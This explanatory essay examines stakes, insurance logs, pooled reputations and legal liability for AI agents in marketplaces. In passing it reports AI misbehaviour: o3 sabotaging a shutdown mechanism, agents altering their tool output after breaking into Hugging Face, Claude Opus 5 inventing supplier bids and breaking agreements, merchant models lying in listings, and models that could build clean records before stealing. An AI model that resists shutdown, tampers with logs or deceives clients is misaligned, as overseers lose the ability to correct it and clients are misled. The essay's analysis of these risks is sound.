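A stake works even when the marketplace has never seen the agent before, and it can be much smaller if the operator has a reputation to lose. With Gatta and colleagues' baseline values and a cost of 3% per period for tying up money, deterring an operator who cares only about the present would take a stake of about 61% of volume. If the operator has a discount factor of 0.9, about 8% is enough, again assuming that reputations change slowly.

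A stake costs honest operators the returns they could have earned on the money elsewhere. In the model, they also put less effort into their work as the stake rises, because extra business becomes less profitable. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of governance for agent economies, calculates a stake of $376,259 for one high-risk task and says that only operators with cheap capital could afford it. A version of the design lowers the stake to $324,000, but an operator would still give up about $89 a day in returns. Small operators could pool their money, but each would then lose only part of the stake if its own agent stole, which weakens the deterrent.

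Somebody also has to establish that a theft took place. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system for this. For the bookkeeper, it would work as follows:

1. The provider promises that the agent will pay only accounts on an approved list, and deposits money that a program on a blockchain controls.
2. Software around the model records every tool call. It sends the client a signed hash of the log after each entry.
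3. A client who spots a forbidden payment files a claim, with a bond to discourage false ones.
4. The provider has three days to hand over the log. If it is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the client wins.
5. Otherwise an independent verifier checks the log against the promise. The client gets the payout and the bond back if the agent broke the promise, and the provider keeps the bond if it did not.

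On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the misses came from customer-service tasks, where the customer's permission appeared only in conversation. When Hua and colleagues changed the software to record permissions as structured data, detection rose to 79.8%. The system also flagged about 7% of runs without a violation, so an honest provider would sometimes lose money. Recording a session cost less than a cent.

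These rates can be put into the restart example, although they come from many kinds of violation, not just theft. With a 20-period wait and a detection rate p, the stake has to be at least

1,000 / p − 1,219

This comes to about 353 at the lower rate and 34 at the higher one, so better records can replace most of the stake.

Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly. A TEE could check this by measuring the software. They also acknowledge that a provider can act as its own client, make its agent break a promise, claim the payout, and empty the reserve before real victims file their claims. Attestation would not prevent this, but a marketplace could, by paying only verified clients or by holding the reserve until other claims had come in.

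Verifying the operator gives the victim someone to sue without requiring anyone to lock up money. Lin and colleagues argue that every agent should be bound to a liable person or organisation, because an AI has no legal standing. The operator's identity need not be public. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for China in which the police ministry's identity service records who holds each reference number, and a separate body records which agents belong to that number. The agent can prove to clients that it has a verified owner without revealing who the owner is.

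This proof may hide too much for reputation. It contains neither the owner's identity nor the reference number, so a client could not tell from it that the bookkeeper and its replacement have the same owner. Somebody with access to the link would have to pass on the complaint or block the new registration. The one-way problem also returns, because under this design a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it. Clients would still have to refuse agents without an owner.

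Inherited records burden honest operators the least, but a thief who doesn't deny the connection between versions can still exploit the timing. If the bookkeeper's operator registers an update an hour after the theft, the new version can inherit forty good reviews before the complaint arrives under the old digest. The marketplace should therefore keep the two versions linked instead of copying the record once, so that later complaints about the old version also count against the new one.

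### Who feels the penalty

In Gatta and colleagues' equations, the agent loses future fees. In practice the fees go to the operator, and the model loses nothing unless its own goals depend on future business. A penalty can still work through the operator, who might choose a more reliable model, require approval for payments to new accounts, or check the agent's work more often. These changes would help even if the theft was the model's mistake.

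Yang and colleagues tested whether models themselves respond to a penalty. Language models acting as merchants wrote product listings and competed for sales. False claims, such as calling a product waterproof, attracted buyers but led to complaints, which lowered the merchant's star rating and later sales. The penalty alone hardly changed how often the models lied. They lied much less when the program added a short note after each fall in the rating, prompting the merchant to reconsider what it had changed. With a memory that retained this lesson, the share of false claims among the details they added fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 for the others.

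Explaining the penalty in advance worked less well. The models often mentioned the penalty in their reasoning, but about half of their added claims were still false. The four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, are well behind current models, which may more readily connect a lost sale with an earlier lie. But an operator who wants a record to influence the model directly should probably feed the losses back to it.

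A capable model may also ignore its reputation because its instructions give it no reason to care. Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year of running vending machines with a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The headline score in this type of test is the money left at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so losing the following year's customers would not affect it.

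The same applies to an operator who plans to leave the market. If the agent in the restart example had only ten periods of work left, even an immediate ban would cost 762, so stealing 1,000 would be profitable. A stake still deters theft, provided the marketplace keeps it until clients have had time to check the last payments.

If a model did care about its future business, it would have a reason to avoid theft, but also to hide any theft it committed. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents looked for ways to tamper with their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, they altered their tools' output. An agent with a reputation to protect should not be able to edit the log that clients use to judge it.

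## How much one copy's record says about another copy

Suppose twenty firms each run a copy of the bookkeeping agent, with the same weights but their own prompts, tools and hosts. Each copy has done 500 jobs. Another firm is about to hire a new copy that has done none, and wants to know how often it will fail. If all copies behaved identically, the firm could treat the 10,000 past jobs as the new copy's own record, but if prompts and tools determined everything, it could learn nothing from them. Pooling, which means using the records of several copies to judge one of them, works better the more alike the copies behave.

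### A formula for combining records

A standard statistical model gives each copy its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution that all the copies share. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its mean, a / (a + b), is the failure rate to expect of a copy with no history. The sum a + b describes how alike the copies are, and the larger it is, the more closely their rates cluster around the mean. Once a copy has failed y of its own n jobs, its expected failure rate becomes

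(a + y) / (a + b + n)

In effect, the other copies' records count as a + b earlier jobs by this copy, of which a failed.

Suppose copies fail 2% of jobs on average, and the new copy fails three of its first ten. The firm should now expect it to fail 6.7% of the time if copies are fairly alike (a + b = 50), or 20.7% of the time if they vary widely (a + b = 5). When copies are fairly alike, hardly any would regularly fail that many jobs, so the three failures are mostly bad luck. When they vary widely, some copies are that bad, and the new one is probably among them.

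| | Copies fairly alike (a + b = 50) | Copies vary widely (a + b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate with no history | 2% | 2% |
| After three failures in ten jobs | 6.7% | 20.7% |
| After 50 jobs without a failure | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Copies that fail more than one job in 10 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Copies that fail less than one job in 1,000 | 5% | 61% |
| Worth of 20 copies' records, 500 jobs each | 927 independent jobs | 119 independent jobs |

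The last row is so much smaller than 10,000 because jobs by the same copy partly repeat the same information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between copies. In this model it equals 1 / (a + b + 1). The records of k copies with m jobs each are worth

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent jobs for estimating the average failure rate. More work by the same twenty copies would hardly help, because their records can never be worth more than 1,020 jobs in the first case or 120 in the second. If 500 copies had done 20 jobs each, the same 10,000 jobs would be worth about 7,286 or 2,400. A marketplace should therefore tell clients how many copies a pooled record comes from as well as how many ratings it contains.

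Even if the firm knew the average failure rate exactly, it wouldn't know the new copy's own rate. When copies vary widely, most almost never fail and a few fail constantly, so hardly any have a rate near the 2% average.

### The same weights on different hosts

The marketplace could estimate a + b from its own records. Published measurements give some idea of what it would find, although most are of ability rather than honesty.

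*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their scores ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% on a mathematics competition and from 80.5% to 86.2% on a programming test. The paper also gives the mathematics gap as 12.5 points, which doesn't match its own table. It attributes the gap partly to services running compressed versions of the model. If the mathematics scores followed a bell curve, their spread would correspond to an a + b of a few hundred, which would make these services more alike than the copies in the first column above.

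Other comparisons found larger differences. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the choice of provider as one of many things that change a model's score. That choice caused the widest swings in Epoch AI's tests, which included GLM-4.6 on 15 providers, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' hosting of its weights. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of the complaints about odd scores to incorrect sampling settings. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents compressed model files in public registries that do not work at all.

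Some hosts also add text to the prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) scanned 75 open-weight services and found nine that counted more tokens than the official prompt format should produce. The largest addition was 25 tokens, but five of the nine added only a single token, which is unlikely to be an instruction.

A difference between hosts doesn't always make a copy worse. *DiFR* (2025) found that hosts of Llama 3.1 8B diverged from a reference copy by varying amounts, and noted that harmless formatting choices could be responsible. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared a DeepSeek model's official service with six other hosts. All six gave a detectably different distribution of answers from the official service, but the size of the difference had little relation to their scores on a science exam.

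Long tasks may be more sensitive to which host runs the model. On one of the six hosts, the model passed 82.6% of the computer tasks that used it least and only 13.6% of those that used it most. Wu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because longer tasks are harder anyway and the gap between this host and the comparison did not grow steadily with length. It still matters for the bookkeeper, which may make hundreds of model calls while reconciling a month of accounts.

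Hosts also differ in ways unrelated to the quality of answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports differences in speed, error handling and the amount of text a host accepts. A copy whose host has a low text limit could fail on a long bank statement that other copies can handle.

Attestation would reveal many of these differences, so the marketplace could pool only copies with matching hashes for their weights and sampling settings. Copies run by the same provider may need less sorting. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested three accounts for each of four chatbots and found no reliable difference in accuracy between accounts. But as the title indicates, the same model could score differently in a chat window than through its API.

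### Different prompts, tools and memories

Prompts and tools can make a much larger difference. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave six models office tasks with simulated email, chat, calendars and documents, and measured how often the models did something harmful, such as sending confidential files to outsiders. With the same wrapper and instructions, the rate ranged from 7% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

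Flash-Lite's rate rose to 33% in a second wrapper. Without a set of general rules in the prompt, its rate was 18% in the first wrapper and 48% in the second, so the same weights varied more between set-ups than six models did within a single set-up. The margins of error are wide: a measured rate of 23% could mean anything from about 11% to 35%. The second wrapper was also unusual because it allowed actions by default, while the first blocked all but a few commands. Two other wrappers changed the rates of the models tested in them by no more than three percentage points.

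A rule that protects one copy can cause another to make a mistake. In one task, a document included an instruction not to amend any contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never violated this restriction in one wrapper. In another, it noticed the restriction but mistook it for an attempt to override its instructions, which its safety rules required it to reject, and it changed all five contracts.

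In *History Anchors* (2026), models chose among four actions in 100 scenarios, each with a history of earlier behaviour. Adding one sentence that asked them to stay consistent with that history raised the share of unsafe choices by 98 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If half of Sonnet's copies had that sentence in their prompts and half did not, a + b would be about 0.04. The copies' average would describe none of them, and a client would learn far more from knowing which prompt a copy had than from knowing the average.

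An agent's own past can have a similar effect. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gave each agent a history containing one request it had handled correctly. This made all 13 models tested more likely to break a rule later. Qwen3.5-9B almost never broke a rule without the precedent, but did in nearly a quarter of episodes with it. A bookkeeping copy that has properly approved an unusual payment may therefore be more likely to approve an improper one than a newly installed copy with the same weights and prompts.

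The marketplace can't correct for such effects with one adjustment per wrapper. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models directly and in three wrappers, and scored 60,112 answers. The choice of wrapper explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. But on questions that tested whether models tell users what they want to hear, one wrapper lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which an average over models would have hidden. This wrapper often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so part of the effect may come from how the test measured safety.

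Some behavior does carry over between copies of a model. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded the instructions given to agents in simulated public services. Depending on the wording, a Llama agent produced any work in 30% to 100% of runs, but each model stayed in the same broad class of outcome under every rewording. Knowing a copy's weights may therefore help more in predicting how it will fail than how often.

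A client judging a new bookkeeper should start with the records of copies that share its weights, prompt and tools. If there are only two or three such copies, the formula can combine their record with the average for a wider group, such as all copies with the same weights and tools.

### Replacing the model and keeping the rest

An operator may change an agent's model and keep everything else. Mittal proposed that such a change should cancel earlier evidence, while Zhao and Zhao argued that the agent survives it. Neither measured how much the agent's conduct changes. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured this for compliance with workplace rules in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*.

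In one experiment, three models received the same persona, which said that rules were non-negotiable, and the same memory of three occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model then faced 96 multiple-choice dilemmas, such as whether to skip a required check for an impatient manager, drawn from 12 regulated fields. After the agent decided, a second message challenged its decision. The 5,760 runs included some without the persona and memory and some that reloaded the same agent.

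| Model | Complied, with persona and memory | Change due to persona and memory |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | +5.8 points |

Kang and colleagues found that reloading the same model changed compliance by less than one point, which supports pooling the records of copies that match in both weights and configuration. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no reliable difference either. Switching between Gemma and GLM changed compliance by 3.3 points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek only just reached statistical significance, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

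Replacing Gemma with GLM would more than double the share of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The persona and memory reliably helped only Gemma, moving it from last place to first. An operator who tested the bookkeeper's prompt on Gemma could therefore lose the benefit by changing models. Asking the agent would not reveal the problem, because every model promised in every run to follow the rules.

Three models and one type of test are too little evidence to settle whether old reviews should still count after an agent changes models. But the results suggest that the answer depends on the old and new models, so a marketplace could run both on the same test jobs before deciding how much to discount the old record.

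Some habits that come from a model's weights also persist across different kinds of work. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao et al., 2026) analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 wrappers. After the effects of task and wrapper were removed, 79 of 318 features were stable for a given model and distinguished it from others. These features cover behaviour such as how often an agent states a plan or says "we", not whether it steals. A feature could qualify even if differences between models accounted for only 10% of the remaining variation (the intraclass correlation), so up to 90% could be between runs of the same model.

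### Failing on the same jobs

Two copies that fail equally often may fail on different jobs or on the same ones. This matters to a firm that uses one copy to check how another reads invoices, because the second copy is little help if it misreads the same ones.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on different serving software. Individual answers often changed more than the overall score did, so copies with similar scores can make some different mistakes. But even unrelated models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that in a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. It was 97% for a text model and a vision model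 based on a close relative of that text model.

Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use models to screen job applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. With 20 employers ranking at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, so shared errors do not explain the whole difference.

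These models are older, but more accurate models tend to share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent. Copies of one model probably share even more errors, which is why a marketplace might cap their combined influence as reviewers.

### What a pooled record can miss

The pooling formula assumes that a copy's jobs are independent draws with a fixed failure rate. Suppose instead that the bookkeeper always pays the wrong account when an invoice combines two currencies with a credit note, and that one job in 10,000 involves such an invoice. One copy has about a 5% chance of getting one in 500 jobs. Twenty copies doing 500 jobs each have a 63% chance of getting at least one between them, so pooling helps. But if all twenty work for firms that trade in one currency, they will never get one. And if one of them does, the formula counts a single failure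 in 10,000 jobs, even though the bookkeeper will fail on every invoice of that kind.

An attacker can also hold back the bad behaviour until it is worthwhile. Kalu and colleagues describe how a contributor to XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool, earned trust through harmless work, became a co-maintainer and then inserted a backdoor, discovered in March 2024. A model trained to steal under certain conditions could build the same kind of record across thousands of copies at once.

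*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a clean record can depend on the setting. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for actions that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. They typically saw none in the first versions of their tests, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. In one of the final scenarios, recent Claude models practically never failed to send an email the user had requested unless their goals conflicted with the user's. Even then they often asked for clarification, which may be harmless. But records from copies without such a conflict would not have predicted this change in behavior.

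A marketplace could account for known conditions in the way Järviniemi and colleagues did, by estimating the effect of each on the odds of failure, p / (1 − p):

log(p / (1 − p)) = base level for the weights + effect of the prompt + effect of the tools + effect of the job

If a certain prompt doubles the odds of failure, a 2% failure rate rises to about 3.9%, and a 33% rate rises to about 50%. The marketplace can make this adjustment only for conditions it has recorded, and only if it has seen enough failures to estimate their effects. Gringras's results show that it would also have to estimate a wrapper's effect separately for each model.

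The most serious fault a pooled record can miss is one that every copy has. Suppose a thousand copies each do one job a day, and each job has a 1% chance of failure. If failures are independent, about ten copies fail every day and clients soon notice. Now suppose instead that all the copies fail together on 1% of days, for example when a bank changes the layout of its statements. The average is still ten failures a day, but most days have none, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 days have none. The pooled record would then show 100,000 jobs without a failure, but those jobs amount to only 100 independent tests for this fault. By the formula for clean checks described earlier, 100,000 independent jobs without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.005%, whereas 100 days without a failure show only that the chance of a bad day is below about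 4.5%.

Some measurements hint that copies of an agent can share faults. In *ClawsBench*, Flash-Lite shared a folder of confidential contracts in all ten runs of one task in one wrapper. A provider can also change a model for all its customers at once. *KBF* (2026) retested eleven hosted models over 64 days and found that one, Qwen3.5-397B, had changed while keeping the same name. The share of its answers that disagreed with its earlier version's rose from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the change also appeared on the official service. Any agent using the model through that service could have changed on the same day, without any edit by its operator.

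When a copy fails, the marketplace can learn more by giving the same job to other copies than by adding the complaint to an average. Suppose the bookkeeper misreads an invoice, and the marketplace sends that invoice, with the names replaced, to ten other copies. If nine make the same mistake, the fault is probably in the weights or something else they share, and clients of every copy need to know. If all ten get it right, the cause is more likely the first copy's prompt, memory or host, or random variation in its output.

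## Whether all copies of a model should share a reputation

Re-running a failed job on other copies may reveal the cause, but the marketplace still has to decide whose record the complaint goes on. Suppose twenty operators each run a copy of the bookkeeping agent for their own clients. The model's weights might have a defect that makes it occasionally misread account numbers, whatever prompt and tools an operator gives it. Or the model might be sound, but one operator tells its copy to send some payments to an account the operator controls.

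### Arguments for one record per model

If every complaint is filed under the weights hash, clients of all twenty operators can see the first losses from the faulty model. Suppose clients stop using an agent once its record shows three wrong payments. The defect then causes three losses if the operators share a record, but sixty if their records are separate, because each operator's clients have to discover the defect for themselves.

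It makes sense for copies of a model to share a reputation because copies with the same weights have some dispositions in common. Sharing also means that complaints about an agent still count after someone renames it or edits its prompt.

A shared record also gives the developer, who can repair the weights when the operators can't, a reason to fix defects quickly, because a defect found by one client can reduce sales everywhere. This works best when the developer earns money from each use. A developer who gives the weights away may lose little when the model's reputation suffers, and can't replace the copies that people have already downloaded.

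The shared record works badly when the operator is dishonest. Nineteen honest operators lose business over a theft they could not have prevented. The thief suffers no more than they do, and can escape the complaint by switching to another model.

### Living off the others' good name

Carelessness causes a similar problem. Suppose all twenty operators do the same number of jobs and check large payments by hand, and 2% of their jobs fail. One operator stops checking to save money, and its failure rate rises to 12%. The shared failure rate rises only to 2.5%. The careless operator keeps the whole saving and looks nearly as reliable as before, while the other nineteen look slightly worse than they are. Every operator has the same incentive to stop checking.

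*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) analyses this problem for human groups such as firms and civil services. A group's reputation matters only when outsiders see its members' conduct imperfectly. Outsiders who saw everything could judge each member directly, and members whose conduct was never seen would have no reason to protect the group's reputation. A marketplace that kept only the weights hash would likewise give operators no reason to protect the shared reputation, because no one could see how careful each operator was.

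The working-paper version, Tirole (1993), shows how a bad reputation can persist after the people who earned it have left. In the bookkeeper example, a client can let an agent make payments or only match invoices, which is worth less but gives a cheat less to exploit. Some operators are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists do whatever benefits them most. A client considering an operator that has cheated learns of the cheating with probability x and otherwise sees a clean record. In each period, some operators leave and new ones replace them.

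If clients trust a clean record, an opportunist stays honest as long as

G < δ × x × (B − b)

where G is the gain from cheating in one period, B − b is the extra income per period from being trusted with payments, and δ is the discount factor multiplied by the chance of staying in the market.

Whether clients trust a clean record depends on how the rest of the group behaves. Suppose 30% of operators are always honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists, x is one half, and 90% of operators stay from one period to the next. If the opportunists act honestly, a client can expect 94% of operators with clean records to be honest. If they cheat, the figure is 44%. A client who wants 75% confidence will therefore allow payments only in the first case.

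Both situations sustain themselves. Opportunists protect a clean record when clients are trusting, because it brings in work. When clients are suspicious, it brings in none, so opportunists cheat and prove the clients right. Two groups with the same mix of people can therefore have opposite reputations.

Suppose the group starts in the trusting situation and all its opportunists cheat in a single period, perhaps because of an unusual temptation. In Tirole's model, they keep cheating afterwards because clients may discover their past anyway. Even if every newcomer behaved honestly, clients would not regain 75% confidence until the seventh period after the first cheating. If cheating gains 40 per period, being trusted is worth 100, and the ordinary discount factor is 0.95, newcomers do better by cheating than by waiting to be trusted. The next generation faces the same suspicion and makes the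 same choice, so trust never returns. Under somewhat stricter conditions, forcing everyone to be honest for one period doesn't restore trust either.

### Where copies differ from members of a human group

Tirole thought it futile to explain the reputations of nations or ethnic groups by intrinsic traits, and traced them to history instead. Copies of a model, however, do share an intrinsic trait, their weights. If the weights are faulty, lasting distrust of every copy is justified until somebody repairs them, but if only some operators were at fault, that distrust is unfair to everyone who came later.

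The marketplace can also avoid part of the trap by showing when it first verified the person or company operating each agent. Distrust becomes permanent in the model because clients don't know how long a supplier has been around, so they can't tell newcomers from the generation that cheated. The date an account was opened wouldn't be enough, because a thief with a new account would also look like a newcomer.

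Operators can change models much more easily than people can change nationality. When a model gets a bad reputation, careful operators have the most to gain from leaving, and their departure makes the remaining operators less careful on average. A good reputation also attracts operators who hope to benefit from it without taking any care.

Tirole also considers firms. Car buyers know the brand but not who built their car, while the manufacturer can dismiss workers it catches doing bad work. A company that hosts its own model can similarly close a reckless operator's account, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone can download the weights. After a period of lax management, a firm may be able to recover only by dismissing everyone, including the honest workers. A developer could likewise replace one version of a model with another, but careful operators would lose their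 shared record. If the new version had the same defect, the developer would have whitewashed the model, giving it a clean record without fixing it.

### Ruining a model on purpose

In Tirole's model, one newcomer replaces each member who leaves, so the group stays the same size. But anyone can add a thousand copies of an open-weight AI model overnight, including a rival who wants to damage the copies' shared reputation.

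Suppose copies of a model have failed 2% of 10,000 jobs. A rival then runs its own copies on another 1,000 jobs and deliberately fails them all. The shared failure rate rises to 10.9%, even though every attestation is genuine. The rival could also pose as the client, so that it is paying itself and loses only the transaction fees.

The marketplace could limit the damage by giving each operator one vote. If twenty operators each have a 2% failure rate and the rival has a 100% failure rate, the average is 6.7% but the median is still 2%. However, a median also hides real defects that affect only a minority of operators. If the model fails on invoices in two currencies and only six of the operators handle such invoices, the median would hardly change.

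Fingerprinting creates another way to damage a model's reputation, because it links altered models to their originals. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, mentions a public version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from which community members had removed most of the safeguards. If that version misbehaved, a marketplace that pooled complaints by ancestry would count them against the original too. It would be safer to apply complaints about a model to its descendants, and to its ancestor only if the ancestor fails the same test.

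### Holding an AI-run company responsible

Perhaps the law should hold something other than the model or the copy responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two alternatives that Hadfield and Koh describe. The law could tie each agent to a responsible human, or make the agent a legal person with assets to pay for the harm it does. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want to combine parts of both.

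Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out AI agents with stable and coherent goals. Thin identity is enough when the human could have prevented the harm. But that person may be abroad, bankrupt, or unable to watch every decision, much as Walmart can't prevent every crime by an employee. The law therefore also punishes the employee, who can choose not to commit the crime. They think the law will similarly need to penalize AI agents, and a penalty works only if it reaches the agent whose goals led to the harm.

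They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if the twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will work. Whether copies should share a penalty depends on whether they pursue the same goals.

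Knowing that two agents run the same model doesn't settle whether they should share a reputation. Two copies of Claude may have identical weights, but they may compete if one has to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen for the same user. A single copy may also be too small a unit to carry a reputation, since one agent can start seventeen copies of itself for a job, hire models from other companies, and shut them all down within minutes. Even exact copies may pursue different things. A copy that aims to help users itself can't meet that aim by leaving the work to another copy, though it could if it aimed only for users to be helped.

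Evidence on how models treat their copies is limited. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the machine held their only copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. The models tested are now old, and a response to one sentence in a prompt doesn't establish a stable goal.

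Instead of working out each agent's goals, the proposal creates a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans own it and AIs run it. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A human registers the company, discloses who owns it, and gives a managing AI its secret key.
2. The manager hands out limited permissions to other AIs. One may only read invoices, for example, while another may spend up to $100.
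3. Banks and clients check each permission against a public registry. Anything an AI does with a valid permission legally counts as an act of the company.
4. If the company causes harm, the victim can claim its assets, including the money it uses to buy computing power.

Because the company's AIs need its money to achieve anything, the manager has a reason to share control only with AIs that have compatible goals. Companies whose managers choose badly lose their money and close. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with coherent goals, however many models they use. A company would also keep its reputation when it changed models.

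This works well in the case of the dishonest operator. The thief's company pays, the other nineteen are unaffected, and limited liability doesn't protect an owner who ordered the theft. It works less well in the case of the faulty model, because twenty companies could each pay for the same defect before anyone connected the cases, unless the marketplace also kept a record for the weights. A thief could also register a new company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that registering and funding each company costs money, so the barrier is again an entry fee.

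### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib base their case for penalties only on behaviour. A system that reliably pursues a goal will tend to avoid actions that would take away its means of doing so, even if it can't feel fear or disappointment.

An AI might also behave well only until it had enough money and power to stop behaving well. They reply that it would seek resources anyway, and that governments can see and confiscate what a registered company owns. Legal income would also make going rogue less attractive, and other companies that profit from an orderly market would have reason to resist a rogue AI. This reply seems weakest against a single catastrophic act, since governments can confiscate assets only afterwards. They answer the worry that A-corps would come to own much of the economy by saying that somebody will receive the gains from automation in any case, and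 that governments could tax these companies and redistribute the money.

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think registration would instead reduce crime. They accept that such companies might move to the most permissive country, but expect that governments could control them through their access to American markets and computing power.

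*The Static Agent Assumption* agrees with their diagnosis but not their remedy. It objects that an agent's aims can shift within a single task, so penalties designed for a stable agent don't work as intended. It adds that bankruptcy removes bad companies too slowly to prevent harm, and that a legal mandate would be hard to undo. It would instead blame whoever chose the configuration that set the harmful objective. That works for the dishonest operator, whose prompt ordered the theft, but not for the faulty model, because no prompt told it to misread account numbers. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think the law can give weight to an AI's apparent intentions without making it a legal person, which would keep humans responsible.

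A bill in Argentina may provide a partial test. In May 2026 the government proposed "automated companies" that could operate without employees, though CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that each would still need a human administrator. The bill, which was still in committee in late September, would make the company liable for damage its AI causes. But in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object that it includes no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may not be able to tell which company to sue. Critics quoted in El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) doubted that courts could attribute an algorithm's actions to a human, even one the company had registered.

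### Separate records, combined for each decision

A marketplace can keep separate records for the weights, the configuration and the operator, much as Kalu and colleagues recommend for open-source contributors. It can use the pattern of complaints to decide which record each complaint belongs on.

Suppose 1% of models have a defect that leads to a complaint against 30% of their operators each month. Suppose also that 1% of operators are dishonest, and that each of these has a 30% chance of a complaint in a month. If k of the twenty operators have a complaint, the marketplace can compare two explanations by multiplying the probabilities:

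faulty model, honest operators: 0.01 × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20 − k)

sound model, dishonest operators: 0.99 × 0.003^k × 0.997^(20 − k)

| Operators with a complaint | More likely explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | A dishonest operator | About 820 to 1 |
| 2 of 20 | Two dishonest operators | About 6 to 1 |
| 3 of 20 | A faulty model | About 25 to 1 |

Suppose twenty competing operators in a marketplace run agents on the same model weights. If one operator is accused of theft, the complaint stays on that operator's record and the other nineteen keep their reputations. If three are accused, the marketplace would record the complaints against the weights, warn everyone who uses them, and clear the operators. But if those three had all bought the same wrapper and the other seventeen had not, it would examine the wrapper first.

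A client can then combine the records. When failures are rare, a rough estimate is

expected failure rate = market average × model factor × configuration factor × operator factor

If the average failure rate in the market is 1%, an operator with half the usual failures who runs a model with three times the usual failures in an ordinary configuration should see a failure rate of about 1.5%. A careful operator therefore still gets credit, even with a poor model. Theft needs different treatment, because a client choosing whom to trust with money should look at the operator's record of dishonesty, not at an average that includes honest mistakes.

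### Where layered records still blame the wrong party

The calculation assumes that a defect is equally likely to affect every operator. If only one of the twenty handles invoices in two currencies, a defect in the weights that affects those invoices produces only one complaint, and the marketplace puts the odds at 820 to 1 that an honest operator is to blame. If the client agreed to release the invoice, running it on other copies would correct the mistake.

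A saboteur could exploit the same rule by using three companies that appear independent and having them all misbehave in the same month. The blame would shift to the model, even though it is sound, and all three companies would be cleared. The marketplace should therefore reproduce a defect on a copy of the model that it controls before it moves complaints off an operator's record.

It can't separate the layers at all if one operator is the only user of a private model and never runs any other. A failure rate of six times the average could then come from a bad model with an ordinary operator, or from an ordinary model with a bad operator. Some failures also come from a particular combination of model and wrapper, as in Gringras's tests, and multiplying separate factors would miss these.

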